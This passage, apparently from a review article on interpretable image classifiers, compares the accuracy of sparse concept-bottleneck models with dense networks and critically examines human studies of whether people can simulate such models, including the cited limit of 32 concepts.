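On three of the four tasks, the dense layer's largest weights don't explain its behavior well. For sentiment and insults, predictions made with only those weights are little or no better than random guessing. The sparse layer keeps nearly all of its accuracy when only its largest weights are used, so a person who reads just those weights has seen most of what determines its predictions.

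Places-10 is the exception, with the sparse layer losing 5.9 points. The dense layer lost nothing when cut down to ten weights per class, so ten features per class were enough for full accuracy. Part of the sparse layer's loss arose because Wong and colleagues accepted a drop of as much as 5% in exchange for a shorter formula. On insults, the sparse layer was 4.4 points more accurate than the dense one, probably because it was less able to fit noise in the training comments. On toxic and obscene comments, it was less accurate by 0.9 and 3.1 points, respectively.

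### Named concepts with about thirty weights per class

The label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues replace the unnamed features with named concepts. "Label-free" means that nobody labels images by hand. The language model GPT-3 lists features that would help to recognise each class, and CLIP supplies the scores from which the concept predictor learns. Oikarinen and colleagues compared these models, at 25 to 35 weights per class, with the original network and with an equally sparse layer over the network's own features:

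| Dataset | Original network, dense | Unnamed features, sparse | Named concepts, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

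The concept models are between 2.4 and 5.0 points less accurate than the dense network. Using named concepts instead of unnamed features doesn't consistently add to the accuracy lost to sparsity, since the concepts did better on three of the five datasets.

A sparse layer over the network's features lost only 0.7 points of accuracy on the bird dataset and 1.8 on ImageNet, where the network had already been trained on the same classes. It lost 5.8 to 11.8 points on the other three datasets, where the network came from a different task. A network that has learned to separate a set of classes probably has features that correspond to them, so a few features are enough. A general-purpose network lacks this advantage, but a list of concepts written for the classes can make up some of the difference.

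*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) includes a similar comparison, again at about 30 weights per class. The dense standard model was the most accurate on every dataset, and its sparse version did poorly.

### Five weights per class

Thirty terms for each class is still a lot to add up. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proposed comparing models at the same *number of effective concepts*, the average number of non-zero weights per class. They recommended reporting accuracy at five, because a user can inspect five concepts without much effort. To get there, they follow the regularisation path to the classifier whose average is closest to five, then remove the smallest weights until the average is five.

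In their tests, cutting the label-free method from about thirty weights per class to five reduced accuracy far more than going from the dense network to thirty. Accuracy fell from 71.95% to 60.30% on ImageNet and from 74.31% to 53.51% on the birds. The earlier step had reduced it by 4.2 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on the birds.

With five weights per class, Srivastava and colleagues' own model, VLG-CBM, scored 73.15% on ImageNet and 75.79% on the birds, within about three points and one point of the dense networks. They used an object detector to find concepts in the training images and trained the concept predictor on the results. But De Santis and colleagues found that the bird model stayed near black-box accuracy when they replaced its concepts with random words, so much of its score comes from leakage, meaning class information that the concept names don't account for.

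If a builder trains with more weights to avoid the loss but shows people only the five largest, those five may not predict the model's outputs. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on the birds by deleting all but the five largest weights for each class. The deletion changed 49% of the label-free model's outputs, so a person who applied its shortened formula perfectly would mispredict the full model about half the time. It changed 81% and 98% of the outputs of two other concept models, but only 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which already averaged five weights per class.

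### Concepts taken from the network's own features

A list of concepts written in advance may omit distinctions that a network relies on. Several newer models instead get their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal features from a long list of components, only a few of which are active for any one input. Each component is a candidate concept. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's features, named each component after the English word with the most similar CLIP representation, and fitted a classifier with an l1 penalty on top.

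De Santis and colleagues, whose model appeared in 2026, apply the autoencoder to a network trained on the task itself. GPT-4.1 looks at images that do and don't activate a component, gives it a name, and marks the concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. A new concept predictor then learns from these annotations. With five weights per class, the model's accuracy compares with the original network's as follows:

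| Dataset | Original network | Five weights per class | Average over budgets of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 76.67% | 72.54% | 73.70% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions, 7 classes) | 79.37% | 69.38% | 73.47% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 71.23% | 73.00% |

Accuracy on ImageNet drops by 4.9 points, compared with about 16 for the label-free method at the same budget. Skin lesions are harder, perhaps because five weights for each of seven classes limit the whole model to 35 concepts.

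De Santis and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy on ImageNet when five concepts make up 95% of a score. Their own model reached 72.18%, the label-free model 62.20%, and the better of two versions of Rao and colleagues' model 60.23%. The last comparison is uneven because that model uses CLIP's general features, while the other two start from a network trained on ImageNet.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, build the list of concepts one at a time. They start with an autoencoder's components and a black-box classifier that acts as a teacher. In each round, the method:

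1. finds the inputs on which the current concept classifier differs most from the teacher;
2. locates the parts of those inputs that matter to the teacher but not yet to the concept classifier;
3. collects the unused concepts that are active there;
4. adds the one that accounts for most of the remaining difference.

On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped identify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped identify golf balls.

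Over six image datasets, the method kept 145 concepts on average, and its accuracy was 0.4 points below the teacher's. When Stammer and colleagues chose concepts at random instead, the method kept 231 concepts and lost 2.1 points. Three of the datasets needed no more than 27 concepts to reach 90% of the method's own final accuracy. Skin lesions were again difficult, needing 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%.

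The datasets have between 7 and 102 classes, so these results don't show that 145 concepts would be enough for ImageNet. A small accuracy gap between the concept classifier and its teacher is also impressive only if the teacher is accurate. In one test on sentences from medical abstracts, the teacher was a language model with no training on the task, and it did only slightly better than chance. The concept classifier beat it by 16 points with about 23 concepts, but reached only 43.81% accuracy. A linear classifier with access to 7,853 autoencoder features reached 70.92%. With a trained teacher, the concept classifier scored 76.03% using 100 concepts, almost exactly the teacher's accuracy.

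### Retraining the network around a short formula

The label-free models and those of De Santis and colleagues keep the underlying network fixed, so the sparse classifier has to use features learned for a dense one. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) also adjusts the network. It selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class, with every weight equal to 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. It then continues training the network with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to the assignment.

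The results for ImageNet can be put beside the earlier ones, because all of these classifiers start from the same type of network (ResNet-50) and have five weights per class, apart from the dense one:

| Classifier | Inputs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dense final layer | 2,048 unnamed features | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer fitted with GLM-SAGA | unnamed features | 58.0% |
| Label-free model | named concepts | 60.30% |
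| De Santis and colleagues | named concepts from an autoencoder | 71.23% |
| VLG-CBM | named concepts, with leakage | 73.15% |
| CHiQPM | 50 unnamed features, network retrained | 75.3% |

CHiQPM loses 0.8 points. It loses 1.3 points on birds (85.3% against 86.6%) and 0.2 on car models (91.9% against 92.1%). Much of the advantage over the GLM-SAGA layer seems to come from retraining. The earlier SLDD-Model also selects its features with GLM-SAGA but then fine-tunes the network, and it reached 72.7% on ImageNet in the same comparison.

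Fifty features can separate 1,000 classes because there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five features out of 50, more than enough for every class to have its own combination. *QPM* (2025), which introduced the method that CHiQPM extends, found that accuracy improved only negligibly beyond 50 features.

CHiQPM's features have no names, which makes the model harder to simulate. Some are easy to interpret from the images that activate them. In a smaller version of the model with three features per class, for example, one feature responds to a bird's red eye and is the only one that distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird. But a person would have to learn 50 such features from pictures before predicting anything. CHiQPM is good evidence that a very short formula can classify ImageNet accurately, but it doesn't show that a short formula made of named concepts can do so.

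### What a budget of five counts

Two models can have the same number of effective concepts and still be very different. Srivastava and colleagues tested one model that keeps its final layer dense and limits the whole list of concepts. At a budget of five, it has five concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its accuracy was 3.77%. The label-free model scored 52.88% with the same CLIP network and budget, because each class could draw its five concepts from a list of thousands.

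Besides weights per class and active concepts per example, researchers measure sparsity by the total number of concepts that at least one class uses. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) varies this number and finds that accuracy nearly levels off at 300 concepts and is reasonable at 50. The number needed didn't depend on the number of classes.

Reducing the weights per class does little to reduce the number of concepts used across all classes. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur et al., 2024) counts the concepts that could affect at least one class score in a label-free model with sparse weights. The model still used 4,238 of 4,521 concepts on ImageNet and an average of 211.9 out of 212 on the bird dataset.

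Schrodi and colleagues reduce the number of active concepts per example with a gate. The gate subtracts a separate threshold from each concept's score and sets any negative result to zero for every class. Training penalises the size of the scores that remain. On ImageNet this left an average of 21 active concepts out of 3,000 and lowered accuracy from 79.60% to 79.03%, compared with 80.9% for the original network. On the bird dataset it left 81 of 200 and barely lowered accuracy. The gate is easier to follow than the switches of Panousis and colleagues, because whether a concept counts depends only on that concept's score.

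The difference between the measures also makes published figures hard to compare. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses Srivastava and colleagues' name for its accuracy score but describes the budget as a limit on active concepts. It reports 34.6% on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than double its baseline. This is much lower than the 71.23% obtained with five weights per class, but the budgets may not count the same thing, and the underlying networks differ.

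The number of concepts used across all classes best approximates the work of predicting the output from a photograph, because a person needs all of them to complete the calculation. By this measure, sparse weights can make the task longer. The dense bird classifier of Koh and colleagues has 22,400 weights and uses 112 concepts. The sparse one from De Santis and colleagues has about 1,000 weights, five per class, and uses 253 concepts. A person using the sparse classifier has far fewer numbers to multiply but must look for more than twice as many concepts.

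A person can compare only a shortlist of plausible classes. Someone looking at a lemon can ignore ImageNet's lorries and dog breeds and compare the formulas for "lemon" and "orange". The work then depends mostly on the number of weights per class, at least if the shortlist includes the class the model predicts. This shortcut is most likely to fail when the model makes a strange mistake, such as classifying the lemon as a tennis ball.

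A person may have to check far more concepts than are active in a given example. AnyBottle goes through its concepts in a fixed order and can stop as soon as its confidence is high enough. It needed two active concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence and three for a boxer dog, while a difficult photograph of a polar bear took 14 to reach 95%. The method skips concepts that score too low to count as active, but a person following the same steps would still have to look for them.

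### Whether the trade-off is real

Wong and colleagues state the usual view that cutting the weights of a layer limits its predictive power. This is true of the fit to the training data, because a sparse linear classifier is a dense one with some weights equal to zero, so the best dense classifier fits at least as well as the best sparse one. The same argument covers a concept bottleneck model in which both parts are linear and the network beneath them is fixed. Its two layers multiply out to a single linear layer over the network's features, and the original classifier could have used those weights.

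The argument is sound, but it doesn't cover new inputs, where a more flexible classifier can do worse because it has fitted noise, as may have happened with the insults. It also assumes that the features stay fixed. CHiQPM changes them, which is how it recovers most of the accuracy that a sparse layer over fixed features loses.

A broader argument is that a model simple enough for a person to step through can be no better than a person at the task. Someone who could run a powerful game-playing program by hand would play as well as the program. If this argument is right, requiring simulatability would rule out every model that outperforms people.

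The reply is that training might discover a very simple rule that nobody knew. People could then follow the rule easily, and it could still be better than anything they did before. Medical scores that a doctor adds up at the bedside are an example when they predict better than the doctor's unaided judgement. The person who made this reply added that deep learning doesn't work this way, so the reply shows what is possible rather than what usually happens. It still shows that the argument is mistaken, because being able to carry out a procedure doesn't mean being able to find it.

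In a concept model, a person can work through the concept classifier by hand while the scores come from a neural network that may detect features the person can't see. The combination could outperform people even though its last step is simple arithmetic. But this helps only a person who receives the model's scores, because someone judging the concepts from the photograph is limited by their own eyesight.

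Cynthia Rudin, who developed the SLIM scoring method with Ustun, argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. In her view, simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as a patient's age and medical history. Lesia Semenova and colleagues, including Rudin, offer an explanation based on what they call the Rashomon set, the set of all models that perform almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, it is likely to contain a simple model, and noisy data tend to make it large.

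Label noise can make a simple model look closer in accuracy to a complicated one. Suppose the rule "bedroom if there is a bed" is right about 95% of rooms and a complicated model is right about 99%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the simple rule agrees with the noisy labels in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of cases, and the complicated model in 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 79.4%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With 1,000 test photographs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the two models are hard to tell apart. The complicated model would also have had to learn from noisy labels, which could easily erase the rest of its lead.

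Benchmarks on tabular data give some support to the view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence for this view. That study focused on generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Each curve can be easy to read even when the model's output is hard to calculate by hand, so the result is more relevant to decomposability than to simulatability.

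The benchmark's own experiments cover 16 interpretable methods and 216 datasets. No method was consistently ahead on the 79 binary classification datasets. The methods included small decision trees, logistic regression and more flexible additive models, so extra flexibility brought no dependable gain there. On the 137 regression datasets, the more flexible methods did consistently better. The benchmark includes no black-box models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy these methods give up compared with one. Methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

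Photographs are a less favourable case for Rudin's argument. Pixels aren't meaningful measurements, and a bird's species can usually be identified from a clear photograph, even among 200 options, so noise is less likely to obscure the difference between a good model and a slightly better one. A classifier for 1,000 classes must also make many more distinctions than one that predicts whether a patient will have a stroke. At five weights per class on ImageNet, the named-concept models still trail the dense network by at least three points, and the closest one benefits from leakage.

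## Experiments in which people carry out the model's calculation

Limiting a classifier to five weights per class sacrifices some accuracy so that a person can work through it by hand. The most direct test of whether people can do this is to give them every input value and ask them only to do the calculation. This comes close to testing Lipton's strict definition of simulatability, because participants don't have to recognize the concepts in an image themselves.

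### Trees, regressions and neural networks on worksheets

The logistic regression worksheet with five products comes from an experiment that Slack and colleagues ran with 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort to answer correctly.

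The models used synthetic data with two, three or five inputs, labelled only with letters so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Slack and colleagues had planned a version with ten inputs but dropped it because pilot participants took too long. The tree appeared as a flow chart. The neural network's worksheet repeated the regression worksheet for every unit. One network with two inputs required 18 multiplications, compared with two for a regression on the same number of inputs.

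Participants then saw the same input with one value changed and had to give the new output. They could look at their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change altered the output half the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either task.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
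|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Random guessing | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

More than a third of participants got the logistic regression wrong, even though it had at most five inputs and the worksheet told them what to do at each step. The share who couldn't do the calculation was probably larger, because some of the correct answers must have been lucky. If everyone who couldn't do it guessed, there would be about 338 lucky answers to match the 338 wrong ones, leaving only 254 people, or 27%, who could run the model. This assumption is crude, since a person can make a small arithmetic slip and still get the right class, but it fits the regression results well. Under it, 423 people should have got both tasks right (the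 254 plus a quarter of the other 676), and 425 did. For trees, the same calculation gives 504 people, or 54%, who could run the model.

The regression was also not significantly easier to simulate than the neural network, with a gap of 36 people out of 930. Slack and colleagues multiplied their p-values by 28 to allow for the number of comparisons they considered, which gives 1.3 here. The uncorrected value is about 0.046, so there may be a small difference that the experiment couldn't establish. They suggest that the similar worksheets may explain the result. A worksheet breaks any model into small sums, so a patient person who can fill in one line can also fill in eighteen.

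The two models differed more clearly when the input was changed. The regression was significantly easier, and answers for the network were not significantly better than guessing. With the regression, a person can find the one product that changes and check whether the total is still on the same side of zero, while in the network the change passes through several units.

People's patience also limits what they can simulate. Some people took more than 30 minutes to simulate a neural network, and Slack and colleagues suspect they kept going only because they feared losing their pay. In a small study in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants simulated a tree or a list of rules faster than a simplified neural network. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

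### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also wanted a number that would predict, without testing more people, how hard a model is to simulate. They chose the number of operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. This corresponds to the second of Lipton's subtypes, the computation needed for a single prediction.

At each branching point in a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end of a branch, and compares the value with a threshold. With these three operations per branching point and two more at the end of the run, an answer at depth 5 takes 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 operations. For a linear model, the count rises with the number of inputs. Each non-zero weight in a sparse classifier adds a multiplication and an addition, so the number of non-zero weights is a rough measure of the operation count.

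Before collecting the data, Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that participants would take longer and be less accurate as the number of operations increased. Participants took longer with all three kinds of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. In the shorter workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls in general as the number of operations increases, but the results for the other two kinds of model don't support such a broad conclusion.

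The design made a trend hard to find for those models. Unlike a tree, a logistic regression takes the same number of operations for every input, so four datasets could produce at most four counts. The counts for regressions also didn't overlap with those for neural networks, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of operation count and model type. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but no tree or regression in the study took that many. Some participants may also have misunderstood the worksheets altogether, and their errors would have little to do with the number of operations.

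Another weakness is that the count treats every operation as equally hard. Checking whether 13 is greater than 11 counts the same as multiplying −218 by 0.2. This could be part of the reason why trees did so well. The survey of formulas by Virgolin and colleagues gives some idea of how much the kind of operation matters. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people and fitted a score that combines how often people were right with how confident they were:

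score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (size) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations nested in one another)

Size counts every variable, constant and operation. Putting part of a formula inside a sine adds one non-arithmetic operation and lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points. Adding another weighted input to a sum introduces a weight, an input, a multiplication and an addition, and lowers the score by only 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 points. By this estimate, the arithmetic operations in a linear concept classifier are the easier kind. The estimate is rough because it is based on 73 averaged data points, explains about half of the variation, and mixes simulatability questions with decomposability questions.

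Researchers still use such counts instead of testing people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) measures a program's running time and memory use, and calls these adequate proxies for Lipton's notions of simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The depth limit has better support, because Slack and colleagues found that people made more errors on decision trees that required longer calculations.

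### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of one type of model, the decision set, which is a collection of if–then rules. For example, a rule might recommend dairy or vegetables when it is rainy and the customer is grumpy. Participants had no relevant knowledge because the customers were aliens, as were the patients who needed medicines in a parallel version. An on-screen dictionary listed which foods counted as dairy and which drugs counted as antibiotics.

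Lage and colleagues ran six experiments with 150 people each. Participants had to give a recommendation that fitted the rules (forward simulation), check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a right suggestion wrong or a wrong one right. A companion report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), adds that every question came with three facts and that participants needed all three.

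The effects on response time, among people who answered correctly, were as follows:

| Change to the decision set | Range tested | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2 to 10 | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2 to 5 | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 1 to 5 | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 2 to 5 | 1.9 s (not significant) | 0.9 s (not significant) |

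Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds, probably because people could skip the rules that didn't apply. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of length is significant in only one of the two settings. The paper's text identifies that setting as the recipes, but the p-values in its table indicate that it is the medicines. Going from one intermediate concept to five added about 24 seconds. Lage and colleagues call these concepts "cognitive chunks", meaning combinations of facts that the rules use as a unit.

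Lage and colleagues expected people to be faster when a chunk had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. Instead, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer with named chunks. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported a similar difference of 12 to 15 seconds. The chunks were new to the participants, who had to look up what each one meant, so the slowdown may not apply to models built from familiar concepts such as "bed". Lage and colleagues propose testing this.

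None of the four changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so harder questions took longer instead of producing more mistakes. Counterfactual questions did produce more mistakes. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering them correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of those for forward simulation.

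The choice of participants probably contributed as well. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed both short practice rounds, along with six people who took more than five minutes over a question, which left 367 of 900 participants. People who have just shown that they can apply such rules may not start making mistakes until there are more than ten. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their participants, including many who apparently couldn't do the task at all. The high error rate in Slack and colleagues' study is therefore compatible with the stable accuracy in Lage and colleagues' study.

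### Three weights or six

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) report the closest recent experiment. They trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms from six measurements, and approximated the networks with decision trees and tables of weights. One group of participants saw trees, another saw weights, and a third saw trees on some trials and weights on others. Short trees had a depth of 2 and long ones a depth of 3, while short tables had three non-zero weights and long ones had six. Participants had to predict the network's output on 40 examples, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory.

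The length of the explanation made no significant difference. This is the most direct test so far of whether a sparser linear formula is easier to simulate, but it could easily have missed a modest effect. The 340 participants were spread over 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and length, with about 28 people in each. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part.

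People correctly predicted 79% of the outputs for mushrooms and 75% for wine when they could see the tree, and 66% for mushrooms when they could see the weights. These figures are close to the 77% and 64% that Slack and colleagues found for trees and regressions, although here someone who used the explanation perfectly would have scored only 90%, because it disagreed with the network on one example in ten. When people had to predict wines from memory, however, those who had learned the weights did better, getting 72% right compared with 64% for those who had learned the tree.

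In a preliminary study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, and few of the strategies they describe involve the full calculation. Some students multiplied roughly and ignored the small terms. Others used only the signs of the weights and judged from bars on the screen whether each value was high or low. One said that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" when the total was close to zero. These shortcuts may explain why three extra weights mattered so little, since people who skip the small terms are already using a shorter formula than the one shown.

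Layout also affects how well people can use a model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people answered questions about a model more accurately from curves that each showed one input than from heatmaps that showed two.

### From worksheets to concept classifiers

Slack and colleagues describe their tasks as a lower bound, meaning that a model doesn't count as interpretable if people fail these tasks. A concept classifier has to pass the same test, though its arithmetic is easier if the concept scores are ones and zeros, because no multiplication is needed.

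The calculation takes longer when there are many classes. The worksheet and wine experiments had only two outputs, so people needed to compute only one total. With five weights per class and graded scores, comparing four plausible classes takes 20 multiplications, more than the 18 in the two-input neural network. An error in one total won't always change which class has the highest total, but judging by these results, many people would not complete the calculation correctly.

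Concept names could raise people's scores, because someone who sees "bed" in a formula can predict "bedroom" without using the weights. The experiments with letters and aliens kept people from using prior knowledge in this way. People would probably score lower if they had to recognise the concepts in a photograph, which none of these experiments required.

None of the linear models that people worked through had more than six inputs. Lage and colleagues cite experiments on housing prices in which longer models were harder to simulate, and other studies in which people found larger models more understandable. The label-free concept models use 25 to 35 weights per class, and the worksheet and wine experiments don't show how much cutting that number to five would help a person.

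## Experiments in which people must recognise the concepts

The worksheet studies gave participants every input value, so nobody had to find concepts in a photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the main test of whether people can do that in 2022, with 125 participants. Later papers cite the study for a limit of 32 concepts, but its participants predicted about as accurately with 32 concepts as with eight.

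### Ticking concepts in a photograph

Each participant saw a photograph, a list of concepts with tick boxes, and formulas for four kinds of scene. They ticked the concepts they could see while software updated the four scores, and then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted. The scenes were labelled only A to D, so participants could not skip the formulas and guess, for example, that a room with a bed was probably a bedroom.

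The formulas, like the 37-term one for bedrooms, were l1-penalised approximations of a scene-recognition network. Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the penalty to get lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts and gave each list to a different group. A fourth group saw no concepts. Its members saw ten photographs that the network had assigned to each scene, then picked the scene that best matched the new photograph. Each group had 25 people, except the 32-concept group, which had 50. People in that group judged five photographs each instead of ten, because the full set was too long and overwhelming.

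| What participants saw | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is recall, the share of a photograph's concepts that participants ticked. Random guessing among four scenes would be correct 25% of the time.

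Participants spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with eight concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, so they may have missed more with the longer list partly because they were hurrying. The longer list may also have been harder because it included "ashcan", "awning" and "pedestal", as well as near-duplicates such as "stairs" and "stairway" or "pot" and "flowerpot". The study can't separate the effect of having more concepts from the effect of having more obscure ones.

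For the three concept groups in the last column, Ramaswamy and colleagues took the scene with the highest score, given each person's ticks, as that person's prediction, instead of counting the answers participants gave. For the example group, they counted the choices people made. The 4.8-point advantage of eight concepts over examples therefore compares a calculation with a human judgement. It is also smaller than its standard error, which is about 7.7 points if the published standard deviations (23.9 and 30.2 points) describe the spread between participants.

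The study used only photographs for which the formula, applied to the dataset's own concept labels, gave the same output as the network. Anyone who ticked exactly the labelled concepts would therefore get the right scene, so every error in the concept groups came from ticking the wrong boxes. This tested recognition without arithmetic, the reverse of the worksheet experiments, whereas a person simulating a model unaided would have to do both.

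### Why prediction held up while recognition fell

If a person recognises each concept independently, they will find three particular concepts 37% of the time with the 71.7% recall measured for eight concepts (0.717³), and 18% of the time with the 56.8% recall measured for 32. If three concepts decided the class and a correct prediction required finding all of them, accuracy should have roughly halved between eight concepts and 32, but it fell by only 1.2 points.

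The practice screen that participants saw before the task helps to explain this. The photograph contains a wall, a floor and a person. Leaving out the concepts that are absent, the formulas are:

- Scene 1 = 0.02 + 3.54 wall + 1.63 floor + 1.25 person
- Scene 2 = 0.42 + 2.43 wall
- Scene 3 = 2.02 + 3.07 wall − 2.24 floor + 1.37 person
- Scene 4 = 0.00 − 1.81 wall − 1.66 floor + 1.38 person

The scores depend on what the person ticks:

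| Ticked | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall, floor, person | 6.44 | 2.85 | 4.22 | −2.09 | Scene 1 |
| wall, floor | 5.19 | 2.85 | 2.85 | −3.47 | Scene 1 |
| floor, person | 2.90 | 0.42 | 1.15 | −0.28 | Scene 1 |
| wall, person | 4.81 | 2.85 | 6.46 | −0.43 | Scene 3 |

The floor alone determines which scene has the highest score. Scene 1 does whenever the person ticks the floor, even if they miss both of the other concepts, and Scene 3 does otherwise. In the published screenshot the floor is unticked, so Scene 3 is ahead. The wall has a larger weight than the floor in both scenes, but it raises both scores by similar amounts, while the floor raises Scene 1's score and lowers Scene 3's. A person with a recall of 71.7% would tick all three concepts 37% of the time but get the right scene 71.7% of the time.

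Recall also leaves out false ticks, so someone who ticked every box would have perfect recall but might predict very badly. False ticks can harm predictions as much as misses do. If the person ticks all three concepts and also a window that isn't there, Scene 1 loses 1.54 points and Scene 3 gains 1.81, which puts Scene 3 ahead by 6.03 to 4.90.

Longer formulas also contain many small weights. In the 32-concept screen, one scene's formula includes −0.04 for a spotlight and another's includes −0.01 for a trade name. A missed spotlight lowers recall as much as a missed skyscraper, whose weight is −2.73 in one formula. If most of the extra misses involved concepts with small weights, recall would fall without much effect on the predictions.

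It is also possible that accuracy fell and the study was too small to detect it. Under the same assumption about the standard deviations, the difference between eight and 32 concepts has a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the results are compatible with a true advantage as large as 12 points for the short list or 10 points for the long one.

### The limit of 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as a strict upper bound, beyond which explanations become much less useful in practice. But 32 was also the length of the longest list they tested, so the recognition task provides no evidence about longer ones. Within the tested range, the evidence for shorter lists comes from recall, time and a question about preferences.

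For the preference question, participants saw a bar chart of how often formulas with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's output. They then chose the length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Another 6% chose 64, and the remaining 12% chose 4.

These preferences depend partly on the chart participants saw. One participant preferred 16 concepts because longer formulas added little correctness, and another chose 32 because it was "the most correct" option. If the chart had shown correctness rising more steeply, more people might have accepted a long list. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers debugging a model might also accept more concepts than these participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

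The recognition task also removed the main advantage of a long formula, which is that it usually reproduces more of the network's outputs. The study included only photographs on which the formula and the network agreed, so both short and long formulas had a fidelity of 100%. Suppose instead that an eight-concept formula had a hypothetical fidelity of 60% and a 32-concept formula had one of 80%. If people applied each formula as well as they did in the study, they would correctly predict about 0.60 × 64.8% = 39% of the network's outputs with the short formula and 0.80 × 63.6% = 51% with the long one, ignoring cases where a mistake in applying the formula happened to match the network's output.

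The limit of 32 concepts refers to a single list shared by all four scenes, so a model can meet it within each class and still exceed it overall. The label-free ImageNet model has 25 to 35 weights per class, close to the limit, but 4,505 concepts in total. A person who had to check all of them at 1.4 seconds each would need almost two hours per photograph.

Later papers often overstate how firm the finding is. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves wrote that people can realistically reason with only a small number of concepts, typically 16 or 32. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites 32 as a strict limit and treats explanations of up to eight concepts as optimal for human accuracy. The claim about eight concepts is based on a difference of 1.2 percentage points, between 64.8% and 63.6%.

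Bogani and colleagues cite the study more cautiously, as a sign that people may find long lists impractical, and they limit their models to six concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) instead keeps the long list but makes it scrollable, so that people see only part of it at first.

A short list of concepts saves a lot of time and people seem to like it, which may be reason enough to use one. But the study gives no clear evidence that people predict a model better with eight concepts than with 32. It also didn't test anyone on fewer than eight, so it can't show whether a list of five would help.

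### Matching photographs to a model's features

Wong and colleagues had found a much clearer benefit of sparsity in 2021. They compared people's predictions for a network with a sparse final layer and the same network with a dense one. The features had no names, so participants saw a synthetic picture for each one, made by adjusting an image until it strongly activated the feature. A number from 0 to 100 below each picture showed the feature's importance.

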